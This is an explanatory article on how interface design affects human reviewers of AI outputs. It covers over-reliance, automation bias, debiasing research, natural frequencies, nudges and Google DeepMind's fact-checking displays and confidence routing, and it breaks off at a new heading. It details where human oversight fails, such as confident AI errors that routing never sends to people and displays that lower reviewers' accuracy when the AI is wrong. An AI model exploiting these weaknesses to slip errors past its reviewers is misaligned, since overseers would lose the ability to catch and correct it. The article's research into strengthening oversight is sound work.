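# Interface design for reducing reviewer error in human oversight of AI outputs

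## What reviewers of AI outputs do and how their errors are measured

In human oversight of AI outputs, reviewers check, rate or approve what an AI system produces, either before someone relies on it or so that developers can train the system on their judgments. Many of the reviewers' mistakes are biased in one direction. Reviewers accept errors that an AI states confidently, prefer polished answers to accurate ones, and miss rare faults. Hiring more reviewers doesn't average out these errors. An organisation can try to train its reviewers, or it can change what they see, such as the evidence next to an answer, a criticism of the answer, the AI's confidence, or the order in which cases arrive. The second approach is called an interface change, and it leaves the reviewers' skills as they were.

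### Three review jobs

The simplest review task is checking an output for errors. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid participants whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. In a typical item, a user asks why some lakes are green, Gemini's answer attributes the color to phosphorus and nitrogen, and the participant has to check the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Participants could search the web. A sentence counted as inaccurate if it contained a single false claim.

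Other reviewers score outputs, or pick the better of two, to produce a training signal. Jain and colleagues used such raters to build an AI fact-checking assistant. They used the raters' side-by-side preferences to train a reward model, which predicts which output a rater would prefer. The reward model then chose the fact-check that participants would see from dozens of candidates. If the raters had favoured tidy reasoning over sound reasoning, the reward model would have learned the same bias and applied it to every item.

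A reviewer may also have to approve the work of an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as editing files or running code. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, covers agents that do research and programming largely on their own. Automated filters flag suspicious actions, and AISI expects that a person will have to confirm any response with serious downsides. That person may not know the code, and nearly all the cases they review are fine.

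### Ground truth, and why agreement can't replace it

To count errors in any of these jobs, researchers need ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. AISI assumes that outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it yet, because the consequences of an action may turn out plainly good or bad. Establishing ground truth takes work. Jain and colleagues had three people from a pool with special training in fact-checking label each sentence, and took the majority label. They dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought contained nothing to check, and reviewed some of the labels themselves. That left 1,918 sentences.

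This is still partly a measure of agreement, but the people who agreed had more training than the reviewers under test and worked separately from them. Agreement among the reviewers under test is much weaker evidence, because they can share a mistake, such as trusting a false statement that is fluently written.

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking data, participants without AI help were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict on each sentence, based on an average of 5.5 ratings, was right 80.6% of the time (the appendix gives 84.7%). If participants had erred independently, the majority verdict of five people who were each right 75% of the time would have been right about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough because the number of ratings varied by sentence, but the shortfall suggests that people tended to go wrong on the same sentences. Between 15 and 20 of every 100 majority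 verdicts were wrong, and a researcher who scored agreement would have counted them as successes.

Some ratings depend only on what people want, and for these, agreement among raters is close to the thing being measured. But most preference ratings also depend partly on facts. A rater who prefers an answer because it looks correct can be wrong about whether it is.

### The ways of being wrong

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice or output that is wrong. Researchers measure it by how much less accurate reviewers with AI advice are than reviewers without it on the cases the AI gets wrong. They need the comparison group because the cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Among the 280 sentences on which Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence, unassisted participants were right on 71.3% of those that the AI also got right, but only 61.5% of those that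 it got wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring AI advice or output that is right.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other available information, is one cause of over-reliance. People can also over-rely after checking diligently. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

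Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases that are correct. If a well-calibrated AI or reviewer gives a hundred answers at 70% confidence, about seventy will be right. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was reasonably well calibrated. Its confidence on the 280 sentences lay between 50% and 62%, and it was right on 60.5% of them.

### Splitting accuracy by whether the AI is right

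A reviewer's average accuracy mixes two quite different abilities. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases on which it is right. Let *R* be the reviewers' accuracy on those cases and *W* their accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = a \times R + (1-a) \times W$$

In this formula, "the AI" means the system the reviewer might defer to. It can be the system that wrote the output or an assistant that gives a verdict on someone else's output.

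Now suppose a new display adds *g* points to *R* and takes *l* points from *W*. Showing the AI's verdict is an obvious candidate for such an effect. Average accuracy changes by *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*. For this to be positive, *a* × *g* has to exceed *l* − *a* × *l*, and collecting the terms in *a* gives the break-even rule:

$$a > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

With *g* = 10 and *l* = 20, the break-even point is 20/30, or two thirds. The display raises the average whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, even though the loss when the AI is wrong is twice the gain when it is right.

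Suppose the display moves reviewers from *R* = 80% and *W* = 60% to *R* = 90% and *W* = 40%. If the AI is right nine times in ten, 1,000 outputs include 900 sound ones and 100 faulty ones. The reviewers now reject 90 sound outputs instead of 180, but they let through 60 faulty outputs instead of 40. Their average rises from 78% to 85%, so a researcher who reported only the average would call the display a success even though reviewers miss more faulty outputs.

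| AI's accuracy | Change in average accuracy | Faulty outputs per 1,000 | Missed without the display | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 points | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| 66.7% | 0 | 333 | 133 | 200 |
| 90% | +7 points | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 99% | +9.7 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In every row, reviewers miss 50% more faults than before. The average improves down the table only because the AI becomes more accurate, which leaves fewer faults to count. If a missed fault does *k* times as much damage as a false alarm, *k* × *l* replaces *l* in the rule. With *k* = 10, the same display needs an AI that is right more than 95% of the time.

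A reviewer who accepts every output provides no oversight, yet has *R* = 100%, *W* = 0 and an average accuracy of exactly *a*. Real reviewers do not always beat that accuracy. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions that Recchia and colleagues used. After doing research, their participants averaged 74% in one group and 73% in the other, which also had AI-written advice on what to look up.

The fact-checking data also show a trade-off between *R* and *W*. When participants saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts together, *R* on the 280 low-confidence sentences rose from 71.3% to 86%. Average accuracy on those sentences rose only from 67.3% to 69.8%, which was not statistically significant. (A chart caption in the paper gives the starting average as 69.3%, but the split figures reproduce the lower number.) Since the AI was right 60.5% of the time, an average of 69.8% implies that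 *W* fell from 61.5% to about 45%. So *g* was about 15 and *l* about 16.5, and the AI's accuracy was a little above the break-even point of 53%. The small change in the average hid a large loss of accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, where a second opinion was most useful.

Averages also transfer poorly between experiments. In some studies, researchers have an AI argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. The equal split helps them estimate *g* and *l*, but it fixes *a* at 50%, well below what anybody would deploy. They can put a realistic *a* into the formula afterwards, but Recchia and colleagues worry that people who know an AI is usually right may defer to it more, which would change *g* and *l* too.

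### Changing the reviewer or changing the task

Oversight therefore needs to raise *W* without lowering *R* too much. Reviewer training aims to do this through instruction, practice or feedback before the review, and an interface change through the display. Research on debiasing (reducing systematic error in judgment) distinguished these two approaches long before anyone reviewed AI outputs. Training is a recurring expense, because an organisation has to train each new reviewer and perhaps retrain everyone when a new model fails in new ways. An interface change reaches every reviewer on the next case, but a bad one also misleads them all.

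AISI lists "systematic human error" as an open research problem because human judgments serve as training signals, so raters' limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots can end up in the model. Most of the remedies it proposes for study change the judging process rather than the raters: weighting judgments by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting them discuss a case first, letting them question the model, and having two copies of a model argue. AISI also assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do, in which case training the raters can close only part of the gap.

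The current text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems with "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must also supply these systems in a way that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias. Neither duty applies yet. An amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

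The awareness requirement looks like the weaker of the two. Jain and colleagues warned participants in several places on the screen that the assistant could mislead them, and *W* still fell by some 16 points when participants saw the assistant's full reasoning and verdicts. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 goes further and generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately. How much this reduces error depends on whether the two people make different mistakes.

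*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' *g* (unrelated to the *g* above), the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation. People working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

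The combination outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 when people alone beat the AI, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI beat people. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro's team guesses that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, oversight gets harder as AI systems overtake their reviewers. However, results varied enormously between experiments, and the pooled figures are a poor guide to any one setting.

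The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, based on 1,955 effect sizes. They underperformed the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, based on the 171 effect sizes where researchers had also tested the AI alone. The exact values are somewhat uncertain because AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and humans audited only 30 papers at each step. The pattern matches the earlier one, and almost all of the studies are new.

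The two analyses differ on displays. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but this was an exploratory comparison across studies and may well reflect other differences between them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of them, so most of this evidence concerns people who had little chance to learn when the AI fails.

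Both meta-analyses also pool overall performance, which can hide a trade-off between *R* and *W*. A display that raises one by 15 points and lowers the other by 16 would appear to have almost no effect. The negative result against the better of the human or the AI alone does not justify removing the reviewer. When the AI alone performs better, it becomes the baseline, and its *W* is zero by definition because nobody is there to catch its errors.

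## Debiasing research on changing the task instead of the judge

The choice between training reviewers and redesigning what they see is a version of a question psychologists asked about human judgment more than forty years ago. In *Debiasing*, Fischhoff (1982) reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate afterwards how predictable an event was, and asked whether the fault lay in the person or the task. People who blame the person will warn, train or replace them, while those who blame the task will look for problems such as a badly worded question or an awkward answer scale. Fischhoff also allowed for a mismatch between the two, where capable people get the information they need in a form they handle badly. Most interface changes for reviewers try to repair such a mismatch.

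Some psychologists attribute errors in judgement almost entirely to the task. Ayton and Pascoe (1995), in *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?*, reviewed arguments that the evidence for cognitive biases may depend on researchers having given people inappropriate tasks. The strongest version of this view implies that the errors should disappear if the task is posed properly, without any retraining.

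*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) turned Fischhoff's distinction into two families of methods, "modify the decision maker" and "modify the environment". In one of its examples, many people start saving for retirement too late because they think investments grow in a straight line, when at a constant rate of interest they grow exponentially. An employer can modify the decision maker by teaching compound interest, or a shortcut such as the rule of 72 (at 6% interest, money doubles in about 72/6 = 12 years). It can also modify the environment by showing staff a graph of how their contributions would grow.

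The graph helps people think better, but other changes to the environment work around people's thinking without changing it. Under Save More Tomorrow, a savings plan that Soll and colleagues describe, employees agree to raise their contributions only out of future pay rises. Their current spending never drops, so the plan works even if their aversion to losses is unchanged.

Soll and colleagues' definition of debiasing includes repackaging facts people already have and supplying facts they could easily have obtained but tend to neglect. It excludes giving people entirely new facts, because they may have been doing their best with what they knew. Putting the source passage next to an answer is therefore debiasing for a reviewer who has web access but seldom uses it, but it is new information for a reviewer who has no way to get at the source. If an experiment's comparison group couldn't look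 anything up, a gain from showing sources is little evidence that the display corrected a bias.

### Why warnings do so little

Fischhoff considered four ways to improve the judge: warning people that a bias might occur, describing its direction, giving some feedback, and running extended training with feedback and coaching. The first three achieved very little, and even intensive, personalised feedback produced only moderate improvement. Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman wrote in *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?* that these findings had held up for 25 years.

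Suppose a screen warns reviewers that fluent answers can be wrong. To benefit from the warning, a reviewer has to notice, forty cases later, that a particular answer is persuasive because it is fluent, then know what to do about that and make the effort to do it. Soll and colleagues describe failures at each of these steps. People who know the right rule often don't recognise the situations it applies to, and fatigue, distraction and time pressure weaken their ability to monitor their own judgment. Noticing is probably the step most likely to fail. People spot biases in others quite well but have a blind spot for their own, and *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) also describes people as generally unaware of how biased they are.

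Changing the display can spare reviewers most of the work of correcting their own judgment. If the screen shows the cited passage beside the answer, a reviewer can see a mismatch without first suspecting their own judgment, remembering a rule or deciding to search. Other interface changes require more effort. A prompt to stop and reflect, for example, still depends on the reviewer having the energy to do so.

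Paying people to be careful is a poor substitute for changing the task. Soll and colleagues report that incentives help when laziness causes the error and do much less otherwise. Incentives can also backfire. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people rewarded for accuracy were more likely to try to improve on a reliable formula with their own hunches, and they did worse than people who got no reward.

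Even a warning that changes behaviour may not improve judgment. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein noted in *Categorical Confidence* that few procedures had reduced overconfidence, and that those few seemed "directive in character", meaning they may only have hinted to people how to change their confidence estimates. Someone who learns that people are usually overconfident can lower every estimate by ten points without getting better at telling what they know from what they don't.

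The same thing can happen in a review. Suppose a warning makes reviewers reject an extra ten in every hundred outputs, among both sound and faulty ones. Accuracy on faulty outputs (*W*) rises by 10 points and accuracy on sound ones (*R*) falls by 10. If 90% of outputs are sound, average accuracy drops by 8 points. An organisation that fears missed faults might accept that trade, even though the warning has only made its reviewers more suspicious of all outputs, not better at telling faulty ones from sound ones.

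Warnings can still help. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) cites an experiment in which a warning about one specific error in stock management led to better reordering decisions. Such a warning requires the reader to recognise and remember much less than a general caution about bias does.

### Counts in place of percentages

One of the most studied changes to a task adds no information whatever. Suppose an automatic checker screens AI outputs and flags some of them for a human reviewer. The screen describes the checker in percentages:

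- 1% of outputs are faulty.
- If an output is faulty, the checker flags it 80% of the time.
- If an output is sound, the checker flags it 9.6% of the time.

The checker has just flagged an output. How likely is it that the output is faulty? A tempting answer is 80%, but that is the chance of a flag given a fault, and the question asks for the chance of a fault given a flag. Bayes' rule, which combines how common faults are with how reliable the flag is, gives the correct answer:

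$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx \frac{0.008}{0.103} \approx 7.8\%$$

The same checker can also be described in counts. Of 1,000 outputs, 10 are faulty, and the checker flags 8 of them. It also flags 95 of the 990 sound outputs. How many of the flagged outputs are faulty?

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
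| Faulty | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

The answer is 8/(8 + 95), or 8 out of 103. Counts like these are natural frequencies, the tallies someone would get by going through a batch of outputs one at a time. They are easier to use than percentages because the 80% is a share of faulty outputs and the 9.6% is a share of sound ones, so a reader has to scale each by the size of its group before comparing them. The 8 and the 95 come from the same batch of 1,000 and already include that scaling.

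Replacing the percent sign with "out of" isn't enough. A screen that says "80 out of 100 faulty outputs and 96 out of 1,000 sound ones" uses frequencies, but they don't show how rare faults are, so the reader still has to multiply. Soll and colleagues also recommend writing "1 out of every 10,000" for 0.01%. That may make a single small probability easier to grasp, but it doesn't help with a problem that combines several.

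Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 people a set of problems with this structure, including a breast-screening problem with the same figures as the checker above. Participants received no training. They reasoned in line with Bayes' rule 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used natural frequencies.

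Later results were less impressive. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) pooled 226 performance estimates from 35 articles. On average, about 4% of people solved the problem when it was stated in percentages, and about 24% solved it when it was stated in natural frequencies. Rewording alone raised the success rate sixfold, which partly supports the people who blamed the task, but about 76% still got the wrong answer.

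McDowell and Jacobs also found that visual aids and shorter problem statements helped in both formats. Pictures can reduce the influence of irrelevant information too. In an experiment that Soll and colleagues describe, participants read patients' anecdotes that should have had no bearing on their choice between bypass surgery with a 75% success rate and an easier procedure with a 50% success rate. The anecdotes swayed them much less when the researchers added 10 × 10 grids of icons, shaded to show how many operations succeed.

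A review screen can do the calculation for the reader. These experiments mostly ruled out that option because they tested whether people could reach the answer themselves. An organisation only wants its reviewers to have the answer, so it can print "8 of every 103 flagged outputs are faulty" on the screen. The 76% failure rate is a reason not to leave the last step to the reviewer.

Knowing how many flagged outputs are faulty helps reviewers judge how suspicious to be, but they still have to inspect the outputs to find the faults. A reviewer who thinks a flag means an 80% chance of a fault may reject every flagged output, discarding 95 sound ones to catch 8 bad ones. One who has learned that the chance is about 8% may be tempted to accept all 103, which would miss every fault the checker caught.

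Someone also has to produce the counts by establishing ground truth for a sample of outputs. The sample has to include outputs that the checker passed, or the two missed faults in the table will never be found. The estimates are also imprecise when faults are rare. If a checker caught 8 of the 10 faults in a sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. All of the figures may need redoing when the developer updates the model.

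### A hundred experiments without a direct comparison

Natural frequencies are one well-studied interface change. Fasolo and colleagues reviewed research on the wider question of whether it works better to change the person or the task. They found 100 experiments in 62 articles from 1986 to 2022. Of the experiments, 32 tested training, warnings or feedback aimed at the person. (Fasolo's team uses "debiasing" only for this group, while Soll and colleagues use it for both approaches.) Another 62 experiments tested choice architecture, which means changing how a decision is structured or how information about it is presented. Examples include setting a default and showing job candidates side by side instead of one at a time. The remaining 6 combined the two approaches.

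Both approaches worked against every category of bias that Fasolo's team distinguished. But none of the 100 experiments compared one approach directly with the other, and the two sets of experiments differ in ways that make an indirect comparison unreliable.

| | Aimed at the person | Choice architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 32 | 62 |
| Average sample size | 232 | 2,254 |
| Share in the laboratory | 71.9% | 38.7% |
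| Share in the field | 15.6% | 35.5% |

The outcomes differ as well. An experiment on training might measure how accurately people estimate something after the lesson, while an experiment on defaults might measure how many employees join a savings scheme. These gains have no common scale. Laboratory participants have usually just finished the training and have few distractions, whereas people in a field experiment are going about their day. If training came out ahead, laboratory conditions might explain part of its advantage.

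Sample size also distorts the comparison. Training studies average 232 participants, and choice architecture studies average 2,254. With participants split evenly between two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.26 standard deviations to be statistically significant in the smaller sample, but only about 0.08 in the larger one. If journals prefer significant results, published effects of training will tend to look larger than those of choice architecture even where the true effects are equal. A few enormous field experiments raise the choice architecture average (the standard deviation of its sample sizes is 6,076), so the averages exaggerate the typical gap, but the direction of the distortion is still fairly clear.

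A fair test would randomly assign reviewers to training, a new display, both or neither, give everyone the same outputs, and score *R* and *W* separately. The six combined experiments partly meet this standard, and their results are mixed. Adding training to a clearer presentation of information helped people choose where to live. In an experiment on health insurance, training did not have the desired effect when combined with a change to the structure of the choice.

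Fasolo's team had no direct comparisons of training and choice architecture, so they offer informed guesses. They expect training to suit complex decisions in changing conditions, because people can carry a way of thinking from one problem to the next. They expect choice architecture to suit organisations where staff leave quickly or have little attention to spare. Reviewing AI outputs arguably fits both descriptions, because the outputs change with every new model and a reviewer with a long queue has no attention to spare. Soll and colleagues lean towards changing the environment for people who are tired or busy, and recommend checklists and formulas for recurring decisions. Their advice, also an informed guess, would favour interface changes for high-volume review.

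Fasolo's team also excluded decision support systems and other technological aids because they are complex and highly customised, which leaves out the experiments closest to a review screen. *Debiasing Judgements Using a Distributed Cognition Approach* (Dharanikota et al., 2024), a review in *Human Factors*, covers some of what they excluded. It defines "technological" debiasing as any redesign of the system around the decision maker, such as how it lays out information, what procedure people follow and who sits in the group. The review found 80 articles with 100 tests, most of them about the design of information. According to the original reports, 80 of the tests were effective, 14 were ineffective and 6 were partly effective.

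An 80% success rate for interface changes is hard to interpret because it counts tiny and large improvements equally, and researchers whose redesigns failed may never have published their results.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

Unpublished failures are also central to a debate about nudges, the best-known form of choice architecture. A nudge changes how a choice appears without removing options or altering incentives much. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is respectable for such cheap interventions.

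Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* and found a corrected average of 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

Two teams can get such different answers from one dataset because the correction for publication bias depends on unpublished results. A small study reaches statistical significance only if its effect is large. So if small studies report large effects and big studies report small ones, a likely explanation is that small studies with small effects were never published. Mertens's team saw signs of this and judged the bias to be moderate. Maier's team fitted several models of how publication might have filtered the results and averaged them, giving more weight to those that explained the data better.

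The corrected figure is also uncertain, because small studies can find larger effects for reasons other than selection. For instance, it is easier to deliver an intervention carefully to eighty people than to eighty thousand. Still, anyone who relies on 0.43 now has to explain why so little of it is due to selection.

The average effect of nudges may not be very useful anyway. Maier's team found that effects varied a lot between studies, so some nudges could work well even if the average is close to zero. Soll and colleagues describe a case in which a default, a type of nudge with a strong reputation, did worse than a suggestion. Researchers wrote to patients aged 60 to 70 who were overdue for a colonoscopy. Some letters came with an appointment already booked, which the patient had to call to change, and others suggested calling to make one. Of the patients with a booked appointment, 63%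 had the procedure, compared with 85% of those who got the suggestion. Soll and colleagues suspect that people resented having something so unpleasant arranged for them. They advise designers to try several methods and run experiments.

Neither 0.43 nor 0.04 predicts the effect of a new review screen, because most nudge studies measure whether people do something, such as save more or eat better, not whether they can tell a true statement from a false one. The dispute still shows how far a published average can mislead, which is a good reason to ask for large experiments on the actual review task.

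### When the designer doesn't know the right answer

A more basic obstacle to borrowing from choice architecture is that designers of review screens don't know in advance which outputs are faulty. If they did, they could delete those outputs and wouldn't need reviewers. A choice architect, as Fasolo and colleagues define the role, first identifies the less biased option and then arranges things so that people pick it. For example, an employer who enrols staff in a pension by default has already concluded that most of them should be saving.

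Defaults show the problem most clearly. Preselecting "accept" helps reviewers when an output is sound and hurts them when it is faulty, and preselecting "reject" does the reverse. Before any correction, Mertens and colleagues' data showed that changes to the structure of a decision, such as defaults, outperformed changes to the information presented. However, these structural changes transfer worst to reviewing AI outputs.

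Designers may still know that a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm, which can justify holding an agent's action until a person approves it. This default makes reviewers more cautious about every case, much as a general warning might, but no better at telling faulty cases from sound ones. Designers may also know overall rates, as in the example of the checker, or that a certain layout helps reviewers whether the output is right or wrong. Soll and colleagues distinguish outcome nudges, which push everybody towards the same result, from process nudges, which help people reach whatever result is right for them. A review screen has to rely mostly on process nudges.

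Fasolo's team proposes training people when the best option is not yet known, and saving choice architecture for when it is. That would count against interface changes for reviewers, who have to judge outputs before anyone knows the answer. But the proposal follows largely from defining choice architecture as steering people to a known option. Presenting information as natural frequencies also changes the environment, and the designer needs to know only the counts for the batch, not anything about the case on the screen. Only a few of the 62 choice-architecture experiments in the review targeted judgment or the search for information, so the proposal has hardly been tested.

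Having software guess the right answer for each case may not get around this obstacle. For pensions and health insurance, Soll and colleagues recommend "smart defaults" that an algorithm selects based on a person's characteristics. A review screen could similarly preselect the checker's verdict. With the checker described above, it would preselect "reject" for 103 outputs, 95 of them sound, and "accept" for 897 outputs, 2 of them faulty. A reviewer who followed every suggestion would catch 8 of the 10 faults but be right only 90.3% of the time, less often than one who approved everything. To do better than the checker, reviewers have to overrule it when it is wrong, and a preselected verdict may make them less inclined to try.

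## Showing evidence, explanations or the AI's verdict

A reviewer who sees a checker's verdict may stop checking. The fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind produces search results, quotations and reasoning as well as a verdict. The team hid different parts of this output from different groups of participants to find out which parts helped.

The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team trained further on fact-checks by skilled human raters. It splits a sentence into separate claims and works through them one by one. In the team's example, a sentence claims that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant portion of the recommended daily value. The output has five layers:

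- Search results: the assistant's queries, with a link and a short snippet for each page they returned.
- Evidence: a numbered list of the most useful quotations. One gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg, and another gives 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of strawberries. A program confirms that each quotation matches the web page word for word.
- Reasoning: a short explanation for each claim, which here compares the two figures.
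- Verdicts: "Accurate" for each claim and for the whole sentence.
- Confidence: "high (95%)".

A participant who sees only the first two layers has to compare 58.8 with 40 and draw a conclusion, while one who sees all five can read the word "Accurate" without making the comparison.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

The team ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted answers, which left about 33 per sentence on average. They used the majority verdict as the AI's rating and the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence score.

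Under confidence routing, people judge only the cases on which the AI is unsure. With a threshold of 0.62, the system accepts the AI's rating on 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences and sends the other 280 to people. Let *s* be the share of cases that people judge, *H* their accuracy on those cases and *A* the AI's accuracy on the same cases. The gain over using the AI alone is

$$\text{gain} = s \times (H - A)$$

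In the first wave of the study, 475 participants rated sentences without help. Their majority verdicts were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. These sentences made up 14.6% of the total, so using the human verdicts for them raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain (p = .012). The team chose the threshold on the same sentences it used to measure the gain, which probably overstates the gain a little, but a range of other thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

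Confidence routing can't catch an AI's confident mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people. The other 125 or so stayed in the final ratings regardless of the display, because reviewers never saw them. Even perfect reviewers would have raised the system's accuracy only to 93.5%.

Routing also changes which displays are worth showing. A participant who always copied the AI's verdict would have been right 87.7% of the time across the whole set, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 uncertain sentences, which is worse than working alone. Jain and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test a display on the cases that routing will send to people.

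### Nine displays for the uncertain cases

In the second wave, the team divided participants into ten separate groups. One group worked without the assistant, and each of the others saw a different display. The groups averaged 72 participants, each of whom rated about 36 sentences. Since everyone could search the web, a gain from showing quotations would count as debiasing in Soll and colleagues' sense.

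Two of the displays left out the assistant's conclusions. One showed only the search results, and the other added the quoted evidence. Six displays showed different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and those with reasoning always included the evidence. The last showed two complete fact-checks of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

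| Display | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | no significant change | 84% | about 46% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

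The 46% is converted from the regression coefficient in the paper's appendix. The gain from evidence was 6 points over the unassisted average of 67.3%, not the 4 points that the paper's main chart implies.

Evidence was the only display that significantly raised average accuracy. Over 280 sentences, the gain was about 14 more correct ratings where the AI was right and 3 more where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts produced about 25 more correct ratings where the AI was right but 18 fewer where it was wrong.

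Search results alone made no clear difference, even though they contained the passages the assistant quoted. The assistant seems to have helped mainly by finding the relevant passage. Participants took longest when they had only the search results, probably because they had to go through all of them themselves.

Showing participants two opposing fact-checks neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored them. The display had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the team had not trained the model to argue both sides. A better version might have more effect, so this result is weak evidence against AI debate in general.

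An AI's verdict may well be safer by itself than with an explanation, but the experiment by Jain and colleagues doesn't show that a verdict by itself is safe. They conclude that people over-rely on a verdict when another layer, such as reasoning or confidence, comes with it, but not when they see the verdict by itself. Their results don't separate the two cases that clearly. On sentences that the AI got wrong, the coefficient for verdict plus confidence was −0.356, just significant (p = .042). Among the displays that showed only a verdict, or no verdict, the largest drop had a coefficient of −0.343 and just missed significance. Both correspond to a fall from 61.5% to about 53%.

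### How solid the gain from evidence is

The team compared nine displays with one unassisted group and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. The p-value for the gain from evidence was .023. If none of the displays had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 19% of the time. That figure is approximate here because the tests share a comparison group. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, raises .023 to .21. It raises the p-value for the gain on sentences that the AI got right from .009 to .08.

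When the interface showed the AI's reasoning and verdict, with or without its confidence score, reviewers did significantly worse on sentences that the AI got wrong, even after the same correction. The experiment therefore supports hiding the AI's conclusions more strongly than it supports expecting its quotations to help.

It also doesn't show that evidence is harmless when the AI is wrong. On sentences the AI got wrong, accuracy was 2.5 points higher with evidence than without, but the standard errors for such comparisons work out at about 4 points, so the data are still compatible with a true loss of 5 points. Evidence did significantly better than the opposing fact-checks and, narrowly, than verdict plus confidence, but its lead over the other displays could be due to chance.

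Jain and colleagues point out another weakness in splitting cases by whether the AI was right. The split depends on the assistant's final verdict, but an assistant can find a good quotation and then misread it. The analysis counts such a case as "AI wrong", even though participants who saw only the quotation would have had sound evidence. Some of the apparent resistance to the AI's errors may come from these cases, in which those participants saw no error.

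The main result for the complete system is weaker still. Confidence routing reached 91.3% when people had evidence and 89.3% when they had no help, but practice could explain some or all of this 2-point difference. The 89.3% comes from the first wave, while the 91.3% comes from a later experiment that was open to everyone who had taken part before, so those participants had more practice. The reported significance test (p = .001) compares the two sets of ratings and doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of evidence.

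The third wave allows a fairer comparison because its assisted and unassisted groups worked at the same time. Routing to unassisted people gave 90.3%, and routing to people with evidence gave 90.5%, a difference of 0.2 points. Both groups had the same number of ratings per sentence, but that number was lower than in the earlier waves, so the majority verdicts aren't strictly comparable across waves.

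### When the raters had more practice

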